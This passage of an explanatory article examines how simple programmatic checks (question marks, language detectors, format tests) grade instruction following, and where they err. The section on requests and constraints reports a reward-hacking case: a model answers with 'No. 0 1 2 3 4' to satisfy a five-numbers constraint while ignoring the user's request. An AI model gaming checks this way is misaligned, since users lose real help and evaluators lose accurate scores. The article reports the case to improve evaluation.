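# Surface checks of instruction following: the question-mark test, language identification and format matching, and how far they can be trusted

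## What a surface check measures and what it stands in for

Most prompts to a language model contain instructions, such as to summarise a contract, answer in German or stay under 100 words. To measure how often a model follows such instructions, researchers need to grade hundreds or thousands of outputs, and often nobody reads them. Instead, a short program checks one visible feature of each output, such as its last character, word count or language, and records a pass or a fail. Such a program is called a surface check. It uses the visible form of an output, without interpreting its meaning, to decide whether the model followed an instruction. Researchers use surface checks to compare models, and developers also use them in training, where the result serves as the model's reward.

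A simple check for the instruction "reply with a question" passes any reply whose last character is a question mark. Suppose a user writes that they have a long train journey on Friday and nothing to read. If the model replies "What kind of books do you like?", both the check and a reader would pass it. If it replies "Try Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?", the check passes it because the title of Philip K. Dick's novel ends in a question mark, but a reader would fail it because it recommends a book and doesn't ask anything. The check can also fail a reply that a reader would pass. Chat models usually make text bold by putting two asterisks on each side of it, so if the model put its question about books in bold, the raw output would end in an asterisk.

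The reader in this example stands for a competent human judging the target property, which is what the instruction asked for. The book recommendation is a false positive because it passes the check but the reader fails it. The bold question, which the reader passes and the check fails, is a false negative.

Working software makes both errors. The documentation page *Question (Naive)*, from a package for analysing conversations, describes a rule that counts a sentence as a question if it ends in a question mark or opens with a listed word such as "where", "is" or "could". The page notes that the rule counts "where I live is a very nice neighborhood" as a question and misses "the project should be updated, should it not". *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the IFEval benchmark, gives an example of the asterisk problem.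 The prompt requires an email to end with a particular sentence, and a program that searches for the exact string fails the email if the model has put that sentence in bold.

### Counting the errors

When a person reads a sample of outputs that the check has already graded, each output falls into one of four cells. The counts below are for an invented sample of 200.

| | Reader passes | Reader fails | Total |
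|---|---|---|---|
| **Check passes** | 90 (true positives) | 30 (false positives) | 120 |
| **Check fails** | 10 (false negatives) | 70 (true negatives) | 80 |
| **Total** | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Three ratios describe the check:

- Precision is the share of the outputs passed by the check that the reader also passes: 90 out of 120, or 75 percent.
- Recall is the share of the outputs passed by the reader that the check also passes: 90 out of 100, or 90 percent.
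- Specificity is the share of the outputs failed by the reader that the check also fails: 70 out of 100, or 70 percent.

By the check's verdicts, the model followed the instruction 60 percent of the time, while the reader's figure is 50 percent. The 30 wrong passes raise the check's figure and the 10 wrong fails lower it, so the errors partly cancel. With 30 of each, the check's figure would be exactly 50 percent even though 60 of the 200 verdicts were wrong, so an accurate total is weak evidence that the individual verdicts are right.

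Precision also depends on the model under test. Suppose the same check, with the same recall and specificity, is run on a better model, one whose outputs the reader passes 160 times out of 200. The check now passes 144 good outputs and 12 bad ones, and its precision rises from 75 to 92 percent because there are fewer bad outputs for it to let through. Recall and specificity therefore carry over better from one model to another, and the correction formulas in the section on validation use them.

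Specificity is easy to neglect when most outputs are good. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) includes human labels for 653 separate requirements in prompts, of which the model had fully met 555. An evaluator that always answered "yes" would match the human labels 85 percent of the time, with a specificity of zero. The paper tests LLM judges, which are language models asked to decide whether an output followed an instruction. Only three of its eleven judge set-ups beat 85 percent on plain accuracy. The judges were still more useful than a constant "yes" because they caught some of the violations, but plain accuracy doesn't show this.

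### When the feature is the instruction, and when it is only a sign of it

Some instructions are about the surface feature itself. Looking for commas directly tests "use no commas", and running a JSON parser directly tests "return valid JSON" (a standard format for structured data). For other instructions, the feature is only a sign that the model did what was asked. If the instruction is "ask what the user needs", a question mark suggests that the model asked a question, but it may not have asked the right one. "Isn't the weather lovely?" would pass the check without asking what the user needs.

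Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, tested whether coding agents, AI systems that write and submit changes to software, obey the written contribution rules of twelve open-source projects. One of these projects, Django, a framework for building websites, asks contributors to write the subject line of each change in the past tense and end it with a period. One line of code can check for the period directly. English tense has no such test, so the check uses a stand-in and passes the subject line if its leading verb ends in "-ed" or appears on a list of 118 irregular past forms such as "made" and "wrote".

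Dang and colleagues compared that tense check with a reader's verdict on 3,661 subject lines and found 99.6 percent agreement. Thirteen of the 14 disagreements were false positives in which the line opened with "Fixed" and a ticket number, which satisfied the check, but the description after it was in the imperative. The other was a false negative on "Doc'd", short for "documented", which was missing from the check's word list. This is a very good result for a word list, but overall agreement does not show what share of the badly phrased lines the check caught.

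Other signs are much weaker. Contributors to Astropy, an astronomy package, are supposed to write "astropy" for the software and "Astropy" for the project behind it. The check accepts either spelling anywhere, so a contributor who swaps them passes. Of the 823 checks in the benchmark, Dang and colleagues label 294 as exact, meaning that the check directly decides whether the rule was followed, and 529 as approximate. When they rescored the agents on the exact checks alone, no model's compliance rate moved by more than 4.7 percentage points, but three of the four models changed rank. Some of that reordering may be because the exact checks cover different rules from the approximate ones.

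Even when an instruction asks for exactly the feature being checked, the code can misidentify that feature, as with the email whose closing sentence was in bold. Zhou and colleagues concede that very few instructions can be completely verified by a program, because there are always edge cases. For example, somebody has to decide whether the comma in "1,000" breaks a ban on commas, and that decision goes into the code even if nobody notices making it.

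*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a system that turns users' corrections into lasting rules for an agent, requires a check to keep the meaning of the original rule, even if a different rule would be easier to verify. A researcher would violate this requirement by instructing a model to ask what the user needs and then reporting the share of replies ending in a question mark as the share that asked. Some instructions have hardly any surface sign that a check could use. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts tone and intended audience in this group and uses LLM judges to check them.

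### The request and the constraint

Many prompts contain both a request, which is the task the user sets, and a constraint, which is a condition on the answer. In "explain how vaccines work in under 100 words", the request is to explain how vaccines work and the constraint is the word limit. A word counter checks only the constraint, so it would pass the one-word reply "No."

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found a similar reply from a real model. They first gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request with no added constraint and got a substantial explanation, which three LLM judges rated 9.33 out of 10 on average. When they added a requirement that the response include exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4". This reply passed the constraint check, but the judges' average rating fell to 2.00.

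The check was right about the constraint, since the reply contains the five numbers. The reply becomes a false positive only when somebody takes the pass to mean that the model followed the whole prompt. People do take it that way. According to Yoon and colleagues, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis measures instruction following solely by the constraint scores on IFBench, a benchmark in which programs check the constraints. *LIFT* (2026), a benchmark and training set from AI21 Labs, criticizes constraint checks for not measuring whether the model did the requested task, and it scores the content of the answer as well as the formatting. Anyone reporting an error rate for a surface check therefore needs to say whether the human readers judged the constraint alone or the constraint and the request together.

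### Why researchers use surface checks anyway

A surface check takes some effort to write, but it needs almost no computation and finishes in the time a person would take to open the file. Dang and colleagues graded 8,000 stored agent runs without calling a model. A check also gives the same output the same verdict every time, so another laboratory can rerun the code and get the same number. The scoring doesn't involve a second model either. Dang and colleagues rejected an LLM judge for their benchmark because it might score the same run differently on a second pass and because one model's compliance would then depend on another model's judgment.

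Human raters are the obvious alternative. They read for meaning, which the target property requires, but they are expensive and still disagree. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) recruited 22 students, tested and trained them, and had two people judge each response independently. Initial agreement was 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the team resolved the discrepancies by discussion. The "reader" in a two-by-two table is usually several people who have reached a shared judgment in this way.

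LLM judges cost much less than people and can grade instructions that leave no clear surface trace. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, a small model, judged the harder constraints in 250 responses. Its agreement with the human annotators was 0.82, compared with 0.94 between the humans. But the score depends on the judge. When Xu and colleagues graded the same responses with three judges, changing the judge moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points, though the ranking of the models hardly changed. They recommend programs for format constraints and LLM judges for the rest, which seems right as long as the format is really what the user asked for.

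### Reliable and still wrong

A check is reliable if it always gives the same result for the same output, and valid if that result correctly indicates whether the output has the target property. The question-mark rule is perfectly reliable, but it wrongly passes the Philip K. Dick recommendation every time.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains that in measurement theory, random error, which varies when someone repeats the measurement, is a problem of reliability, while systematic error is a problem of validity. A fixed program has no random error of its own, so any error it has is systematic, and running it again does not reduce that error. Grading ten times as many outputs narrows the margin around the estimate but does not correct the systematic error.

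LLM judges can be inconsistent, and they can also be consistently wrong. When Lee and colleagues put the same question to a judge five times with random sampling switched on, the verdict changed at least once for 3 percent of requirements with the steadiest judge and for 35 percent with the least steady. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, found judges that gave consistent but wrong scores, each erring in its own direction. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited texts, sometimes changing the quality being judged and sometimes leaving it intact. Judges that held steady when they should averaged 0.945 for steadiness but only 0.319 for detecting a real change.

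Researchers ask the same question about whole benchmarks. They call it construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures what its makers intend. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a design element, such as the score format, produced more similar rankings than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept.

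## The question-mark test: did the model ask a question?

The question-mark test has several versions, which give different verdicts on quite ordinary replies. These four cover most uses:

```
contains        "?" in reply
last_char       reply.strip().endswith("?")
last_sentence   strip_closers(reply).endswith("?")
count           reply.count("?")
```

The `strip` function removes spaces and line breaks from the ends of the reply. `strip_closers` also removes any quotation marks, brackets, asterisks and emoji after the final punctuation mark, so `last_sentence` tests the punctuation that ends the last sentence. `count` returns a number, and the other versions return a pass or a fail.

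Suppose the user with the long train journey and nothing to read is talking to a model that has been told to find out what people like before recommending a book. The table shows eight replies the model might give. The last column shows a reader's judgment, which is a pass if the reply tries to find out what the user likes.

| Reply | contains | last_char | last_sentence | count | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
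| What do you like to read? Novels? History? | pass | pass | pass | 3 | pass |
| I wonder if you'd prefer a novel or something factual. | fail | fail | fail | 0 | pass |
| Did you know Agatha Christie set a murder on a train? Try Murder on the Orient Express. | pass | fail | fail | 1 | fail |
| Try Middlemarch. Who doesn't love a long novel? | pass | pass | pass | 1 | fail |
| Try Rebecca. Every reader asks, "What is her name?" | pass | fail | pass | 1 | fail |
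| Try Middlemarch. Would you like me to suggest something shorter? | pass | pass | pass | 1 | fail |
| What kind of books do you like? 📚 | pass | fail | pass | 1 | pass |
| What kind of books do you like? I'll suggest some once I know. | pass | fail | fail | 1 | pass |

Each of the three pass-or-fail rules gets five of the eight replies wrong, though not the same five. The replies are deliberately awkward, so the totals don't show how often the rules fail in practice. `contains` passes anything with a question mark in it, including the remark about Agatha Christie. `last_char` rightly fails that remark, but it also fails a genuine question because of an emoji. `last_sentence` passes the question with the emoji, but it also wrongly passes the quoted question about Rebecca, which `last_char` fails only because of the closing quotation mark. All three fail "I wonder if you'd prefer a novel",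 which is grammatically a statement, although most people would answer it.

The best version of the test depends on the instruction. If the model only had to include a question for the user, the reader would pass the offer to suggest something shorter, and `contains` would fit best. `last_sentence` suits "End with a question". `count` suits "Ask one question at a time", since a model can break that instruction by asking several questions in one turn, but somebody has to decide whether "Novels?" and "History?" are separate questions.

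### Small talk with too many questions

Researchers who built chatbots for small talk were using the test by 2019. Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, describe a competition in which chatbots talked to crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks. Each side received a short invented personality and tried to get to know the other. A model from the company Hugging Face came first on all three automatic measures, but the crowdworkers preferred a model called Lost in Conversation. They rated their enjoyment of it at 3.11 out of 4, compared with 2.68 for Hugging Face's. To find out why, the organizers reread a sample of the conversations blind. A common complaint was that the Hugging Face model asked too many questions.

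They tested this complaint by counting how often a reply began with a question word, such as "who", "what" or "how", and how often it contained a question mark. In its 100 conversations, the Hugging Face model began a reply with a question word 107 times, while humans did so 12 times. Dinan and colleagues tentatively concluded that asking too many questions had kept the model from winning.

One or both of these counts would misclassify several lines in the paper's transcripts. One person writes "I am good thank you, how are you.", which asks a question without a question mark. The question word also comes too late in the line, so the other count would miss it too. A volunteer answers a bot with "no not a big fan of sport?", which has a question mark but isn't a question. One bot writes "What video games?." with a stray period after the mark, so `contains` would pass it and `last_char` would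 fail it. Such errors could hardly explain a gap of 107 to 12. A crude count can confirm that one model is far out of line, but it would be much less useful for ranking two models that differ by a few percent.

*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) counted an utterance as containing a question if and only if it contained a question mark. The researchers trained a chatbot with a control setting from 0 to 10, where 7 meant that 70 percent of its utterances should contain a question mark. Across the settings, the actual share ranged from 1.40 to 97.72 percent. When they added a penalty for repeating pairs of words, the share at the top setting fell to 79.67 percent, because the penalty discouraged pairs that many questions need, such as "do you" and "what is".

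Crowdworkers then talked to the chatbot at different settings and rated it. They found it most engaging when 65.7 percent of its utterances contained a question mark, compared with 28.8 percent in the human-written conversations. They rated it the best listener when the figure was 48.9 percent. Even when nearly every utterance had a question mark, only 11.9 percent of the crowdworkers said it asked too many questions. See and colleagues note, however, that the task told people to get to know each other, and that people may be less tolerant of questions in real conversations.

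In the same paper, the researchers also tried a cruder way to get more questions. Instead of training the model, they raised the probability of each item on a list of question words, including the question mark. Raising it too far produced replies such as "What???????" and "Who? When? How?". Lowering it discouraged harmless statements such as "I'm learning how to knit". The trained dial avoided this problem, probably because the model had learned it from human conversations, where question marks nearly always come with real questions. The researchers preferred the question mark to the word list because it captures question-asking more directly. The crowdworkers' ratings give this choice some support, since crowdworkers found the chatbot more inquisitive when the researchers turned up the dial. But each rating covered a whole conversation, so the ratings cannot show how often the question-mark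 test was wrong about a single reply.

### Hazarika and colleagues' audit

Hazarika, Namazifar and Hakkani-Tür (2021), in *Zero-Shot Controlled Generation with Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, did check individual replies. They wanted to make a chatbot ask more questions without retraining it. They had built the chatbot by training BART-base, a small language model, on conversations between crowdworkers. They ran 1,000 questions through the model's encoder, which turns text into numbers, then averaged the results and added this average to the encoded conversation the chatbot was replying to. With this and two other adjustments to the model's internal workings, the number of replies containing a question mark rose from 58.2 to 83.4 out of 200, averaged over five runs.

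To check whether question marks indicated real questions, Hazarika and colleagues had two annotators judge whether each of 200 replies from the fully adjusted system contained a valid question. They disagreed on only four replies and settled those by discussion. Measured against their judgments, the question-mark test had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.87.

The paper gives these ratios without the underlying counts, but the counts can be worked out from them:

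| | Annotators: question | Annotators: no question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question mark** | 80 | 1 | 81 |
| **No question mark** | 12 | 107 | 119 |
| **Total** | 92 | 108 | 200 |

With these counts, precision is 80 out of 81, or 0.988, and recall is 80 out of 92, or 0.870. The paper also reports a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.99 for using the absence of a mark to identify replies without a question. The table gives 107 out of 119, or 0.899, and 107 out of 108, or 0.991. The mark matches the annotators' judgment on 187 of the 200 replies, or 93.5 percent, which the paper rounds to 0.94. Because the published figures are rounded, 77, 78 or 79 true passes would fit them as well as 80, but only with the same 12 misses and single false pass. The total of 81 replies with a mark is close to the average of 83.4 that the paper reports for this system.

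One published figure does not fit. The paper gives the agreement between the mark and the annotators as a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.935. Alpha, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance. The mark says "question" for 40.5 percent of the replies and the annotators for 46 percent, so if the two were unrelated they would still agree on about 50.8 percent. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they actually achieve:

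(0.935 − 0.508) / (1 − 0.508) = 0.87

Alpha estimates chance agreement slightly differently but also comes to 0.87. The reported 0.935 is exactly the uncorrected agreement, so the paper probably mislabels it. An agreement of 0.87 is still high.

The question-mark test counted 81 replies as asking something, while the annotators counted 92. It missed 12 of those 92 and wrongly counted one other reply. All 12 misses were of the "I wonder" type, such as one that begins "I wonder if it was the NFL's tracking chips". The paper says elsewhere that questions without a question mark are rare, which is hard to reconcile with 12 out of 92. The same system also wrote "I wonder if he ever got hit by a bus?" with a question mark, so whether such a sentence passed depended on how the model punctuated it.

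This matters for the paper's main comparison because the annotators read replies only from the fully adjusted system. The count of question marks understates the effect of the adjustments if the unadjusted chatbot wrote "I wonder" less often than the adjusted one, and overstates it if the unadjusted chatbot wrote it more often. An audit of one system cannot rule out this problem, called differential error, in which a check's error rates differ between the systems being compared.

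The near-perfect precision also depends on what the annotators were looking for. Hazarika and colleagues give "Did you know that Bruce Lee was a great dancer?" as an example of an inquisitive reply. It is phrased as a question, but its purpose is to tell the user a fact. Annotators looking for attempts to learn something from the user would have failed such replies, and precision would have been lower.

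### From forty tokens to a full page

Hazarika and colleagues limited each reply to 40 tokens (word fragments), or about 30 English words. A reply that short has room for only one or two sentences, which leaves few places for a stray question mark. A modern assistant may write a page or more, which can include headings such as "What is a fixed-rate mortgage?", practice questions, draft emails with questions for someone else, and web addresses or program code that use the question mark as a symbol. Any of these would pass `contains`.

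Length alone can greatly reduce the specificity of `contains`. Suppose each sentence independently has a 1 percent chance of containing a question mark that doesn't mark a question to the user. A two-sentence reply would then contain such a mark 2 percent of the time and a 40-sentence reply 33 percent of the time, so specificity would fall from 98 to 67 percent.

In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) used rules and an LLM judge, rather than the question mark alone, to identify questions that assistants asked in four public collections of real conversations. They first used the rules to find candidate questions and remove obvious false positives, including quizzes, templates, code blocks, invented dialogue and questions that the user had asked the model to write. The judge then read each remaining candidate together with the user's message and the full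 reply, and decided whether the assistant was really asking the user something. On a sample of 300 examples, the judge agreed with human annotators on this 87 percent of the time (kappa = 0.80).

This is lower than the 0.87 for the question mark in the Alexa audit, but the judge was not necessarily worse, because the task was harder. The Alexa annotators only had to decide whether a short reply contained a question. Borah and colleagues had already removed the easy cases, and their annotators had to decide whom the question was for. Agreement among these annotators was only 82 percent on the 20 examples they all labelled.

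Even a question addressed to the user may not call for an answer. "Why not?" means "yes" after somebody suggests coffee, but it asks for a reason after somebody says not to take the usual route. Ikumariegbe, Blanco and Riloff (2025), in *Studying Rhetorically Ambiguous Questions*, use this pair to show that the same words can be rhetorical in one conversation and sincere in another, so no rule based only on the question's wording can separate the two. They collected 1,000 questions from the discussion site Reddit, all ending in "Why", "What", "Why not", "So" or "How", and had annotators judge each one in context. Two annotators working independently reached a kappa of 0.66, so people find the distinction fairly hard too.

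Position was the best surface clue. Of the "Why?" questions that sincerely asked for information, 57 percent came at the very end of the post, compared with 9 percent of the rhetorical ones. The other four endings showed the same pattern. This supports `last_sentence` over `contains`, but a rule that accepted only "Why?" questions at the end of a post would miss 43 percent of the sincere ones. About 81 percent of the questions it accepted would be sincere, compared with 41 percent of all the "Why?" questions in this data.

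Language models did somewhat better when given the surrounding text. The best one that Ikumariegbe and colleagues tested, a version of GPT-4o trained on their own examples, scored 0.79 on macro-averaged F1, which combines precision and recall and weights the two kinds of question equally. However, they chose these questions for their ambiguity, so rhetorical questions are much more common in their data than in ordinary talk. They describe two earlier collections, one of general dialogue, where 6 percent of the questions were rhetorical, and one from a British talk show, where 14 percent were. Neither figure comes from AI assistants, which may use rhetorical questions more or less often than people do.

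With assistants, the closing offer is probably a bigger problem. In *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'*, a TechRadar columnist complains that ChatGPT keeps ending its answers with offers such as "Want me to put all that information in a handy table?" An offer like this passes every version of the test, including `last_sentence`, because it comes where a sincere question would. It is a real question in that the user can say yes or no, but the model has already given its answer, and the offer doesn't help it find out what the user originally wanted. Borah and colleagues put "Would you like me to continue?" in a separate class of questions that keep the conversation going, and found that this was one of the largest classes in WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

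The same columnist notes that ChatGPT sometimes makes the offer as a statement beginning "Let me know if you want", which has no question mark. If an update switched a model from "Want me to" to "Let me know if", its score on the question-mark test would drop sharply even though it still made the same offers.

A list of typical phrases can find both forms. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) used such a list on GPT-5.4's answers to 383 prompts about purchases and found soft offers of further help in 4.31 percent of the answers. The list isn't exhaustive, so the true share may be higher, and prompts about brands and products may not be typical of what people ask. To test whether a model asked a sincere question, an evaluator could use a similar list to remove the offers before looking for question marks.

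### Asking for the information the task needs

Users leave things out, so developers often instruct a model to ask questions, with wording such as "if the request is unclear, ask for what you need before answering". To follow this instruction, the model has to ask, ask about the right thing, and wait for the answer. Looking for a question mark checks only the first of these, and it misses requests that don't have one, such as "Please send me the data".

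Yin (2026), in *Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints*, shows that asking for missing information and waiting for it can be very different behaviors. The study tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models, on requests that lacked the information needed to answer them. For example, one user asked what had gone wrong with an experiment but gave no details of it. In one condition, the instructions told the model to say that the information was insufficient, ask for what was missing and give no advice until the user provided it.

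A program ran the conversations and used regular expressions (text-matching patterns) to check each reply for the typical wording of a request for information. When a pattern matched, the program answered that the user had nothing more to provide and that the model should complete the task with the available data. Two LLM judges later read each whole conversation. They gave the strictest label only if the model kept asking for the missing information after being told to proceed and did not give a substantive answer without it.

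Each model had 15 conversations in this condition. For the three largest models, the results were:

| Model size | Patterns matched | Kept asking, gave no answer | Asked, then answered anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| 14 billion parameters | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 32 billion parameters | 15 | 5 | 10 |

If Yin had used the patterns as the measure, the 7-billion and 32-billion models would have tied at 100 percent, with the 14-billion model at 80 percent. On a full reading, the 14-billion model never waited for the information. In all 42 conversations where the patterns matched, the judge whose labels appear in the last column also found a request for information, but in 26 of them the model then went ahead without an answer. Yin used the patterns only to decide when to send the follow-up and took the results from the judges' reading, which avoids counting a model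 as waiting just because it asked.

The study is small, with three prompts and five samples of each per model, and no people labelled the conversations. The two judges gave the same label in 86.3 percent of cases on these tasks, but they may make the same mistakes. The strict label is also demanding, because the user has just told the model to carry on, and a refusal would annoy some users. Even so, the difference between 12 and 0 for the same model is far too large to result from a few doubtful labels.

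Other recent measurements of clarifying questions also rely on a reader, usually an LLM judge. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) gives models problems with missing information, and the judge decides whether the response asked for that information or went straight to an answer. A separate prompt is used to check whether the model noticed the need to ask, since a model can notice that something is missing and answer anyway. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), the judge first decides whether the latest message is a clarifying question or a final answer, and it uses a list of points that the assistant must settle before answering. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) also grades what the question is about. A model loses 4 of its 10 points if its questions don't target the most important missing information.

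A count of questions does not measure whether a model asked about the crucial fact. *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's chat model asked six or more questions in 61.0 percent of its responses to people facing major decisions, while GPT-4o asked none in 42.3 percent. This is a large difference in style, but under the scoring rule in *HumanAgencyBench*, six questions that did not ask about the crucial fact would score lower than a single question that did.

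The unit of counting also changes the result. Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025), in *Generation Space Size*, collected ten replies from each model to every ambiguous prompt and had GPT-4o decide whether any of the ten contained a clarifying question. If a model asked a question in a random 5 percent of its replies, it would ask at least once on about 40 percent of the prompts, though a user who sent one ambiguous prompt would have only a 5 percent chance of getting a question back.

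LLM judges make mistakes here too. In *Clarify or Answer* (2026), which covers questions about images that can't be answered without more context, a GPT-based judge agreed with people on 84 percent of verdicts about the models' clarifying questions, with a kappa of 0.66. The question-mark test was right 93.5 percent of the time in the Alexa audit, but it had the much easier task of detecting whether there was a question at all. The judge may still be more informative for a developer, because it assesses whether the question was useful.

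### Missing and foreign question marks

People often leave out the question mark when they type quickly. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) looks at conversations in which one person tells another how to build with coloured blocks. One builder asks "how should they be oriented" without any punctuation. Speech transcripts may also lack punctuation. If speech recognition software has added it, the question-mark test depends on which sentences the software classified as questions.

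A list of opening words can help with unpunctuated text. The 25 words in *Question (Naive)* include "how", so the rule would catch the builder's question, but it would miss "were you looking for a novel" because the list lacks "was" and "were". No such list will catch a statement that only the speaker's rising tone turns into a question, such as "you've read it already".

In other writing systems, the text may contain a question mark that the code isn't checking for. Chinese and Japanese text normally uses a full-width question mark (？), which is a different character from the ordinary one, so all four versions of the test would miss it. A standard clean-up step called NFKC normalization converts the full-width mark to the ordinary one. It doesn't convert the Arabic question mark (؟), so a programmer has to add that one to the rule by hand.

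Formal Japanese often omits the question mark. "どんな本が好きですか。" ("What kind of books do you like?") ends with the particle か (*ka*), which marks it as a question, and a full stop. A rule for Japanese could therefore also accept sentences that end in か. But people commonly say "そうですか。" (literally "is that so") to mean "I see". The rule would produce a false positive here, much as the question-mark test does with a rhetorical question in English.

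The Greek question mark looks like an English semicolon (;). Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, has a separate code for the Greek mark but treats it as equivalent to the semicolon, so normalization replaces the Greek mark with a semicolon. A rule that accepted semicolons would work reasonably well on Greek replies but would wrongly pass a lot of English prose and program code. The researcher therefore has to know a reply's language before choosing which mark to look for.

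## Language identification: did the model answer in the language asked for?

A language identifier, or language detector, is a program that uses statistics on a text's letters to guess its language. An evaluator who has told a model to answer in German can run one on every reply and pass those it labels as German. This looks safer than the question-mark test because German is exactly what the evaluator asked for, though some ordinary replies contain little evidence for the program's guess.

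### From letters to probabilities

Older identifiers count short sequences of characters. They cut "Guten Tag" into overlapping pieces such as "Gut", "ute" and "ten", then check how common each piece is in each language. *KréyoLID From Language Identification Towards Language Mining* (2025) notes that by the 1990s such methods had reached 99 percent accuracy on reasonably long documents, each written in a single common language. Short texts, closely related languages and texts that mix languages proved much harder.

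Naive Bayes, a common way to combine the pieces, multiplies the evidence from each piece as if they were independent. Suppose French and English are the only candidates and start out equally likely, and every piece of the text is 1.1 times as common in French as in English. Ten pieces make French about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰) times as likely as English, a probability of 72 percent. A hundred make it about 13,800 times as likely, or 99.99 percent.

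The Python package langdetect works roughly like this and covers 55 languages. It samples the text at random, so unlike most surface checks, it can label a short or ambiguous reply differently on different runs unless the programmer fixes the random seed.

Newer identifiers such as fastText and Google's CLD3 feed the character sequences into a small neural network. CLD3's network ends in a softmax, a function that turns its scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Because these probabilities cover only the languages the network was trained on, the network still labels a text in any other language as one of them.

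### What the evaluator has to decide

The same identifier can give very different results depending on how much text it receives at a time. If one line of a ten-line German reply is in English, a check on the whole reply will almost certainly pass it, while a line-by-line check will find the English. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026), a study of summaries, reports both whole-reply and line-by-line results, along with a third measure based on the script of each token.

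The evaluator also needs a threshold for how probable the requested language must be. Requiring a probability of, say, 90 percent passes fewer replies than accepting the most probable language, and it will wrongly fail some short ones. In *What Language is This?* (2026), one threshold for all languages gave a better overall score than separate thresholds, but it did more harm to languages with little training data, which the overall score doesn't show.

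Finally, some replies have no language to detect. If the answer is "42" or a thumbs-up emoji, langdetect raises an error instead of returning a label. The evaluator can pass the reply, fail it or leave it out. IFEval's language checker passes it, which is reasonable for "42" but lenient for a row of dashes.

### Pangolin, the German-speaking chatbot

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) used langdetect to test whether a model can act on a fact it has only read in training. They trained GPT-3 and LLaMA models on up to 300 differently worded descriptions of each of seven invented chatbots, including Pangolin, which answers in German. None of the descriptions showed Pangolin answering anything. The researchers then asked the models in English, without mentioning German, how Pangolin would respond to everyday questions such as "How do I file my taxes?"

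In outline, their rule for scoring a reply was:

```
if uppercase_share(reply) > 2/3:             fail
elif langdetect.detect(reply) == "de":       pass
else:                                        fail
```

The first line is there because the detector misidentified text that was mostly in capitals. Ordinary writing contains few long runs of capitals, so an identifier trained on it handles them poorly. The rule prevents English in capitals from counting as German, but it also fails any German in capitals.

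This trade was sensible because successes were rare. In the main version of the test, LLaMA-7B answered in German 9 percent of the time, and the largest GPT-3 model scored zero. If a model never answered in German, a detector that mislabelled 5 percent of its English replies as German would make it appear to have a new ability. False negatives would only make a small effect look slightly smaller.

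In a harder version, the prompt identified Pangolin only by a description, such as the company that made it. With one wording of this prompt, GPT-3 models answered most of the test questions in German. Berglund and colleagues argue that the models must have combined facts from separate training documents. The language check supports this fairly well, since a model has little other reason to answer an English question in German, and identifiers easily tell German from English.

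### Is the detector's confidence a degree of compliance?

Berglund and colleagues needed only a yes or no for each reply. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) used langdetect's probability as a score between 0 and 1 to study whether a chatbot gradually stops following its system prompt, the standing instruction it receives before a conversation starts.

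They had two copies of the same model talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. One prompt was "Always reply in French." To test the chatbot at a given round, the researchers went back to that point in the conversation, replaced the other chatbot's message with a fixed question, such as "What do you do in London as a tourist?", and scored the new answer. For French, the scoring code was essentially:

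```
for lang in detect_langs(reply):
    if lang.lang == "fr":
        return lang.prob
return 0
```

Li and colleagues wrote 100 system prompts, each with its own scoring function, and averaged the scores over 200 conversations between two chatbots with randomly paired prompts. The average for LLaMA2-chat-70B fell markedly within eight rounds, and the model increasingly followed the other chatbot's prompt. Language was only one of five prompt categories, so the average doesn't show how quickly the model stopped answering in French when its prompt required it.

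Despite its name, `get_french_percentage` returns a probability, as a comment in the code correctly says. The probability that a text is French can be far from the percentage of the text that is French. The table extends the earlier example, in which each French piece of text is 1.1 times as common in French as in English, and the reverse holds for each English piece.

| Reply | French pieces | English pieces | Share in French | Probability of French |
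|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, all French | 10 | 0 | 100% | 72% |
| Long, all French | 100 | 0 | 100% | 99.99% |
| Long, one third English | 100 | 50 | 67% | 99.2% |

The reply that is one third English scores higher than the short one entirely in French. Real text is less regular than this, but a detector's confidence still depends heavily on how much text it is given, and on a long reply it is usually close to 0 or 1. The confidence score therefore doesn't measure how much of a reply is in the requested language.

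An average over many conversations is still informative. If most scores are close to 0 or 1, the average is roughly the share of replies that are mainly in French, and a drop from 0.9 to 0.7 probably means more replies have switched language. It could also mean the replies have become shorter. For a single reply, counting the lines or words in French is a better measure of the degree of compliance.

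### Counting lines and words

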